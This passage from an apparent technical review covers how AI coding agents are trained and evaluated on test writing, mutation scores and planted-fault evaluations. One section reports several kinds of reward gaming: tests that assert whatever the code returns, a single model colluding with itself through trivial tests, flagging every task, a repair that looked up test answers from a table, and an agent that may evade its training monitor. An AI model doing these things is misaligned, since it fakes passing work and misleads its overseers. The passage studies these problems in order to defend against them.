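CodeContests is the most informative row because its faults are wrong programs that people submitted to programming contests. Both kinds of training helped there, although the model had trained only on mutants. Some of the gain came from writing more valid tests, since only 13.8% of the untrained model's tests passed on the correct program. Test validity can't explain Ockhamareto's lead over MIST-RL, because MIST-RL had slightly more valid tests.

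The limit of five tests favours Ockhamareto, which writes about three tests per function. The other methods write 12 to 16, so the limit excludes most of their tests.

A more serious weakness is that Ockhamareto writes many wrong tests. On UnLeakedTestBench, 31% of its tests failed on the correct program, and a user without a trusted program couldn't easily tell these false alarms from real bugs. The reward does little to discourage wrong tests. If 30% of a suite's tests are wrong, correcting them all raises the quality score by 0.06, as much as killing another 7.5% of the mutants. Increasing the weight on per-test credit lowered the share of valid tests from 77% with no such credit to 63% at the highest setting.

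### Feedback and opponents

Surviving mutants can also help a model that receives no further training. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gave Llama 3.3 a list of the mutants that its tests had missed or never reached, and asked for more tests. For one function, which checks whether a date is valid, the model's tests killed 53% of the mutants with an ordinary prompt, and four rounds of asking for more tests didn't raise the score. The full method killed all of them after two rounds.

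On two sets of Java programs, this feedback and some changes to the prompt produced mutation scores of 89.5% and 89.1%, compared with 77.9% and 69.9% for an ordinary prompt. But the model was graded on mutants it had already seen, and summarising the code for the model contributed more to the final score than the feedback did.

*Test vs Mutant* (Chang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) avoided the first problem by grading on real bugs. In its system, AdverTest, one agent writes tests and another writes mutants. The mutant writer targets lines that the tests don't reach and lines where earlier mutants survived. The test writer then tries to kill the new mutants, and it always gets the last turn.

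AdverTest detected 66.6% of 200 real Java bugs, compared with 61.4% for the best existing method based on language models. In one case, a charting program crashed if a block was wider than its container. The first tests missed this bug, and they also missed a mutant that replaced a maximum with a minimum in the same calculation. Trying to kill that mutant led the test writer to test a block that was too wide.

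The researchers removed or replaced parts of the system on 50 of the bugs:

| What guided the test writer | Bugs detected |
|---|---|
| Mutants written by a language model | 27 of 50 |
| Mutants written by fixed rules | 23 |
| Coverage only | 17 |
| Nothing after the first attempt | 13 |

Mutants helped considerably more than coverage, but a difference of four bugs is weak evidence that language models write better mutants. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that all the tools worked from the corrected program. A mutant can undo part of the correction and hint at the original bug, which is help that an agent checking its own faulty code wouldn't have.

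### How an agent could game the reward

A test that always fails kills every mutant. MIST-RL guards against this by running each test on the correct program first. Tests can fail on correct code even when nobody is cheating. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026), a language model wrote tests meant to reject faulty repairs, and 65 of the 105 that gave a clear result (61.9%) also failed on the correct repair. Some had a wrong import path, while others asserted the opposite of the documented behaviour.

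Asking another model to judge the tests isn't an adequate substitute for running them. Rajan could check 61 verdicts that a test blocked a particular faulty repair, and 30 were wrong. In 14 of those 30 cases, the test also failed on the correct repair, and in the other 16 it passed on both the faulty and the correct repair. Running each test on both repairs catches both kinds of error.

A model can kill mutants by asserting whatever the program currently returns, which preserves any existing bug. When an exact comparison fails, the system by Wang, Xu and colleagues explicitly instructs the model to replace the expected value with the program's actual output.

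MIST-RL and Ockhamareto don't rule this out, because in both the model sees the correct program during training. They can teach a model which inputs to try without teaching it to check whether the code is correct. A better design shows the model a faulty program and uses a hidden correct one to decide the reward, so that a test that copies the faulty program's wrong output gets no reward. *ATGen* (2025) comes close to this. Its test-writing model sees the problem and a faulty program, and training optimises both how accurate the expected outputs are and how often the tests expose faults. A second model keeps supplying faulty programs that pass the current test, so the task gets harder as the test-writing model improves.

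**Tests fitted to the mutation rules.** MIST-RL's rules change "less than" to one of three other comparisons and raise or lower numbers by one. A model could learn to test only for these changes and overlook a missing special case, which none of the rules produce. Mixing faults from several sources or using an opponent that adapts makes this harder. The small gain in choosing between real programs is consistent with some overfitting to the rules, but doesn't prove it.

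According to *Code-A1* (2026), a single model that writes both the code and the tests can collude with itself by writing trivial tests that its own code passes. *Code-A1* instead trains two models with opposing rewards, one for passing tests and the other for exposing defects. The test writer's reward also depends on whether its tests are valid. According to the survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), UTRL also uses two models and combines rewards for valid tests with rewards for tests that distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones.

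**Flagging everything.** In a review task, an agent can report a fault every time. In the example at the start of this section, this strategy earns 0.20 in bonuses. If the deduction for using it is 0.01, its net reward is 0.19, compared with 0.11 for a discriminating check. Including clean tasks as controls and penalising false alarms can remove this advantage. With a penalty of 0.40, the net reward for flagging everything falls to −0.01, while a discriminating check that raises a false alarm on 10% of clean tasks still gets 0.09.

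The penalty has to be at least pB/(1 − p), or an agent could raise its expected reward by flagging every task. If the developer planted faults in 80% of the tasks, the minimum penalty would rise to 1.60. Some models may need this correction from the start. In the stroke study described earlier, GPT-6 Astra reported problems in most audits of clean models, although nothing in the study rewarded it for that.

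### Why to grade on held-out faults

Once training rewards a model for killing certain mutants, its score on similar mutants partly measures how well it has learned the rules used to generate them. Testing the model on held-out faults avoids this problem. The contest submissions in CodeContests are well suited to this because they come from a different source and were not used in training.

Rewards for writing code show what can happen when the measure and the reward are the same. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the developers of the Qwen models, describes a coding agent that trained on tests and learned shortcuts, such as looking up the original repair online. The researchers then trained another version with a monitor that penalised suspicious behaviour. These are the averages over three benchmarks:

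| Share of attempts | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 68.8% | 61.1% |
| Passed without a detected shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a detected shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |

Anyone who looked only at the tests would have chosen the worse agent. But the 0.6% figure has the same weakness, because it comes from the monitor that the agent trained against. The agent may have stopped taking shortcuts, or it may have found some that the monitor misses. A separate monitor, or people reading a sample of the transcripts, could help show which happened.

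How weak a set of tests appears also depends on which model is looking for gaps in it. Rajan had models write wrong repairs for 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks and counted the tasks where at least one repair passed the tests but behaved differently from the correct one. Claude Sonnet 4 produced such a repair for 11 tasks, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so for 28 or 29 in each of three runs. Both models could see part of the correct repair. Without it, Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on about 16 tasks. Some of these repairs may be valid alternatives, but the comparison suggests that faults chosen to challenge one model may be too easy for its successor.

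Such gaps have already affected training data. Rajan examined 873 repairs that had passed their tests, from a set used to train an open coding agent. A model reviewer judged 60 (6.9%) to be wrong. One of these repairs detected the random numbers used in its test and looked up the answers in a table. No person checked the reviewer's verdicts, but each was based on a difference that appeared when Rajan ran the code.

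Rajan also applied the idea of mutation testing to the graders. In 40 scientific tasks, a program corrupted the correct output in known ways, for example by scaling it or shuffling its rows. Five graders accepted clearly wrong output, and none of the attacks by AI models had exposed them, so a developer should test a grader with both methods before using it to assign rewards.

### Whether the agent checks when nobody asks

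The trained models above wrote tests on request, so their scores don't show whether they would test a script when asked only for the script. The same limitation applies to CURE, which trains a code writer and a test writer together. *RM-RF* (2026) reports that CURE's test writer also helps when a system uses extra computation to get a better answer. But there the system requests the tests, so the model doesn't have to decide to check.

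The numerical example suggests that the habit of checking may not last. Once the planted faults and their bonus are gone, a discriminating check adds 0.05 to the task reward but incurs a penalty of 0.10. If the developer goes back to training on ordinary tasks with the same penalty, the agent has an incentive to stop checking. Occasional planted faults could prevent this, as long as the agent can't tell which tasks contain them.

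The experiment proposed earlier for the display hypothesis could also test for carry-over if it included one more group. This group would earn a bonus only for catching planted faults. If it finds more held-out faults than the other groups only when asked to check, it has learned how to check but not to do so unprompted. If it also finds more when nobody asks, the training has carried over. The evaluator should then reduce the share of jobs with faults from half to one in 20, to see whether the agent keeps checking when most checks find nothing.

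## A worked evaluation from sampling to verdict

Suppose a company is choosing between two agents to maintain its reporting scripts and produce figures from its records. It wants to know how well each one checks its work. The company, the agents and their results in this section are invented for illustration, but the findings of named studies are real.

An evaluator prepares 60 tasks. Each is an ordinary request, such as adding a region column to the monthly revenue report. Every task has a faulty version, which contains one held-out fault, such as a join that counts an order twice, and a clean version, which is identical except that it lacks the fault. Neither version's request mentions faults or checking. Agents A and B each attempt both versions of every task five times, so each agent has 300 runs on faulty versions and 300 on clean ones.

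"It verified its work" can mean five different things, so an evaluator who chose the measure after seeing the results could pick one that favours a particular agent. This evaluator chooses the *detection rate* beforehand. It is the share of faulty runs in which a check shows the fault and the agent recognises it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) also recommends defining exactly what an evaluation measures before running it. That guide is mainly for automated tests of models, but notes that many of its practices apply to agents.

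### Why 300 runs are not 300 observations

Agent B detects the fault in 180 of its 300 faulty runs, or 60%. If the runs were independent, the 95% margin of error would be 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4/300), or 5.5 percentage points. But an agent that misses the repeated order once will probably miss it again, as B's results for each task show:

| Runs that detected the fault, out of five | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
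|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 10 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 10 | 20 |

On half of the tasks, all five runs had the same outcome. If that were true of every task, the 300 runs would be worth only 60 observations. The *within-task correlation* ρ measures how close the results come to this extreme:

ρ = variance between tasks / (variance between tasks + variance within tasks).

Here the two variances are about equal, so ρ is about 0.5. With R runs per task, clustering multiplies the variance of the detection rate by the *design effect*:

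design effect = 1 + (R − 1)ρ = 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3.

The 300 runs therefore give as much information as 300/3 = 100 independent ones, so the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4/100), or about 10 percentage points. B's detection rate could plausibly be from 50% to 70%.

An evaluator can get nearly the same answer without estimating ρ by averaging the five runs of each task and treating the 60 averages as the data. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this for repeated answers to the same question. The 60 averages have a standard deviation of 0.383, and 1.96 × 0.383/√60 gives a margin of 9.7 points.

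A correlation of 0.5 is realistic for agents. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports values from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a set of questions that require reasoning and tools. That range would put B's margin between 8 and 11 points. Results can cluster even more strongly on coding tasks. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent attempted 128 tasks eight times each. It never solved 83 and always solved ten, so only 35 tasks had mixed results.

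Clustering matters even more when a test has few tasks and many runs of each. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, found that agents noticed a plausible but wrong tool result in 58.8% of 374 trials. Treating the trials as independent would give a margin of error of 5 points. But the trials covered only 24 tasks, with about 16 trials each. If the correlation were 0.5 here too, the design effect would be about 8 and the margin about 14 points.

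The right margin also depends on which tasks the company cares about. NIST's *New Report* on statistical models distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of test items from accuracy on the wider population of similar items. If the company cared only about these 60 tasks, the choice of tasks would add no uncertainty, and B's margin would be 3.9 points. It wants to know about future jobs, so the margin is about 10 points. The naive margin of 5.5 points is too wide for these 60 tasks and too narrow for future jobs. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem with 99 programming problems and models that answered in a single step. Intervals that pooled all the runs were about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the necessary width for the fixed set.

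Tasks can form clusters too. If the evaluator planted all 60 faults in the same five databases, an agent that misunderstood one database might fail a dozen tasks. *OpenGameEval* (2026) checked for this because its 84 tasks shared 11 game files, and found that sharing made almost no difference. That won't hold for every evaluation, but an evaluator can check by resampling whole databases instead of single tasks.

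### More tasks or more runs

For N tasks with R runs each and a detection rate p, the variance of the measured rate is

p(1 − p) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/R] / N.

More tasks reduce the whole expression, while more runs reduce only the part with R in it. With p at 60% and ρ at 0.5, the margins are:

| Tasks | Runs per task | Faulty runs | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 60 | 12.4 |
| 60 | 5 | 300 | 9.6 |
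| 60 | 10 | 600 | 9.2 |
| 60 | Unlimited | – | 8.8 |
| 120 | 5 | 600 | 6.8 |
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 5.5 |

Doubling the number of runs per task narrows the margin by less than half a point, while doubling the number of tasks narrows it by nearly three. Mustahsan and colleagues reach the same conclusion for a fixed number of runs. In their example, running 100 tasks four times gives a standard error 68% lower than running ten tasks 40 times. (Their paper also has a standard-error formula that divides by the total number of runs. Anyone who used it here would be back at the misleading 5.5 points.)

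Repeating tasks is still useful because, with one run each, the evaluator couldn't tell whether B's misses were consistent or random. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), whose authors use five runs per task, argues that the difference matters in practice because consistent failures can be targeted. The company could add its own check for the kinds of fault in the ten tasks where B never succeeded, but it could do much less about faults that B catches in some runs and misses in others.

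If repeating every task costs too much, repeating a random subset can be enough. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) ran 880 coding tasks once and a random 220 of them a second time. For a fixed set of planned runs, this design gave narrower intervals than spreading the same number of runs at random in 15 of 16 model configurations.

Building tasks also costs money. Zhou and colleagues give the most precise number of runs per task for a fixed budget as

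R* = √[(variance within tasks × cost of a task) / (variance between tasks × cost of a run)].

Suppose each task costs $250 to build and validate, and one round of both versions with both agents costs $10. The two variances are equal, so R* is √(250/10), or five runs per task. The whole evaluation costs $18,000. For the same money, the evaluator could run 69 tasks once each, with a margin of 11.6 points, or 51 tasks ten times each, with a margin of 10.0, so too many runs per task would widen the margin less than too few.

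### Where the faulty runs fail

Agent A's detection rate is 48%, lower than B's. To find out why, the evaluator reads A's transcripts and records how far each faulty run got. The counts below are per 100 faulty runs, and each rate is the share of runs in the row above that reached the current row's stage.

| Stage | Runs | Rate | A drop here points to | Test that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
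| Took some checking step | 92 | 92% | No habit of checking, or too little time | Ask a random half of the agents to check, with the same time limit |
| Ran a check that exercised the fault | 70 | 76% | Poor choice of inputs or files | Supply the input that triggers the fault |
| Saw the fault in the result | 48 | 69% | A loose comparison, no expected value, or inattention | Run the same check on the clean version |
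| Fixed the fault | 41 | 85% | Weak repair skills, or ignoring the result | Tell the agent where the fault is |
| Reported the work truthfully | 38 | 93% | Overclaiming, or losing track of a long run | Ask directly about each false claim |

A check exercises the fault if the fault changes a value that the check computes. Rerunning the revenue script exercises it because the total includes the 400 twice, but confirming that the report has a region column does not.

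In 22 runs, A's checks don't exercise the fault, and in another 22 they do but A doesn't notice it. The second 22 are a larger share of the runs that reached that stage, because fewer runs did. A could miss the fault for several reasons, and the evaluator can narrow them down by running A's own check on both versions of the task. If an assertion passes on both, it is too loose. If the output differs, as 1,150 and 750 would, A had the evidence but didn't recognise it. The evaluator can then give A the ledger total. If A now notices the fault, it needed an expected value to compare against. If it still doesn't, it is probably not reading the output carefully.

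The seven runs in which A saw the fault but didn't fix it also need a closer look. A may have tried and failed to repair the fault in some runs and ignored it in others. Replaying a run with an altered result can show whether A responds to its checks at all. The evaluator should also read the reports from these seven runs, because an agent that can't fix a fault can still warn the user about it. The 38 truthful reports in the table don't include such warnings.

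The rates for later stages cover only the runs that reached them, and those runs probably had easier faults. If A's checks exercised every fault, A might well recognise fewer than 69% of them.

Counting checks alone would give A a score of 92% and miss most of its problems. *FeatureArc* (2026) shows how little such a count can reveal. Its coding agents built software in stages, and after a failed stage they failed to notice the earlier errors 94.9% of the time. Yet Claude Opus 5.5 spent about 15% of its tool calls on testing, both when the previous stage had failed and when it hadn't.

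Final scores can also obscure why agents fail. DeepSeek-V4-Pro resolved 40.5% of software issues in Codex and 39.3% in Claude Code, according to *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026). In Codex, 23.9% of attempts failed at implementation or verification, compared with 7.4% in Claude Code, where more attempts failed because the agent had missed a requirement. Better testing would probably help the model more in Codex.

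### Comparing the two agents

Here are the results for both agents, again as percentages of their faulty or clean runs:

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took some checking step | 92% | 78% | A |
| Check exercised the fault | 70% | 68% | A |
| Detected the fault | 48% | 60% | B |
| Fixed the fault | 41% | 50% | B |
| Fixed it and reported truthfully | 38% | 42% | B |
| Truthful reports among fixed runs | 93% | 84% | A |
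| False alarms on clean tasks | 5% | 15% | A |
| Correct work spoiled on clean tasks | 1% | 4% | A |
| Cost per run | $3 | $2 | B |

A checks more often, but B's checks reveal more faults. On the main measure, B leads by 12 points.

Because both agents attempted the same tasks, and some tasks are hard for both, B's lead is better judged from the differences on each task than from the agents' separate intervals. Miller recommends analysing these differences, and Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, also recommends comparing outcomes item by item. If the results are treated as independent, B's 12-point lead has a margin of almost 14 points, so it could be chance. If the agents' task averages have a correlation of 0.5, analysing the differences reduces the margin to just under 10 points, and the 95% interval for B's lead runs from about 2 to 22.

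The company was somewhat lucky to get a clear result. If B's true lead is 12 points, an evaluation of this size would find a significant difference only about two times in three. Raising that to 80% would take about 80 tasks. Detecting smaller differences takes far more data. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on the same 500 tasks. Each agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and setting the model's sampling randomness to zero didn't remove the variation. A lead of two or three points from one run of each agent could easily be noise.

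B's higher detection rate comes with three times as many false alarms. A has the higher sensitivity index, 1.59 against 1.29, so B's lead may partly reflect a greater readiness to raise an alarm. Whether that is a problem depends on how many ordinary jobs contain a fault. If w is that share, the proportion of jobs that end with correct work is

- 0.41w + 0.99(1 − w) for A
- 0.50w + 0.96(1 − w) for B.

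If 10% of jobs contain a fault, A gets 93.2% right and B gets 91.4%. If 40% do, A gets 75.8% right and B gets 77.6%. They are equal at 25%, but this threshold is only a rough guide because it depends on A spoiling three clean runs and B spoiling 12, and B's 12 could come from just a few tasks.

The evaluator should therefore report that B detects more planted faults and raises more false alarms. If agents will change the records without supervision and few jobs contain faults, A is the safer choice on these figures. If a person reviews every proposed change, B's false alarms take some of that person's time but don't spoil the work, and its higher detection rate matters more.

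The ranking of real agents can also depend on which behaviour is measured. Kraishan compared reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families. The reasoning models noticed tool failures 9.3 points less often but changed their next action 10.4 points more often, and there was no clear difference in how often the two groups recovered.

### What the report must state

NIST announced a draft guide to automated evaluations, which also covers agents, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. As the Princeton comment describes it, the draft covers documenting the settings, measuring uncertainty, sharing results for individual items and qualifying the conclusions. For a test with planted faults, a report needs at least these eight entries:

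| What to state | Entry for the invented evaluation |
|---|---|
| Agent and tool versions | Model, reasoning setting, agent software, tools and dates of the runs |
| Prompt wording | Full instructions and requests, with no mention of faults or checking |
| Source of the faults | 40 from the company's past mistakes, 20 from an outsider |
| Validity checks | Every fault changes the final result; a reviewer with the evidence finds it and doesn't report it in the clean version |
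| False alarms | 15 of 300 clean runs for A, 45 of 300 for B |
| Intervals | B's lead is 12 points, with a 95% interval of 2 to 22 based on differences within tasks |
| Exclusions | Six tasks dropped before the first run because the fault had no effect; no runs dropped |
| Cost | $15,000 for the tasks and $3,000 for the runs |

The versions have to include the software around the model, because the company tested two complete agents and can't conclude that one model is better than the other. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 22 benchmarks and found that they ranked combinations of model and software reliably, but often ranked models much less reliably. To compare the models, the evaluator would have to run each one in several kinds of agent software, because adding more tasks would barely help.

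The source of the faults limits what we can conclude from the detection rate. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* reports a perfect score, but its planted failures matched the detector's rules.

If a language model decides whether an agent noticed a fault, the validity checks should include comparing its verdicts with human ones. In Kraishan's study, the model and a person agreed on 85.9% of 92 trials. Errors in the remaining 14.1% could create or hide a 12-point difference between two agents if they affected one more than the other.

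Excluding runs can change the result just as much. Kraishan dropped 226 of 1,920 trials because the agent never triggered the fault. This was reasonable, since the fault didn't exist until the agent called the right tool. In the company's evaluation, the fault is in the files from the start, so an agent that never opens the faulty file has missed the fault. If this happened in 30 of B's runs and the evaluator dropped them, B's detection rate would rise from 60% to 67% even though its checking was no better.
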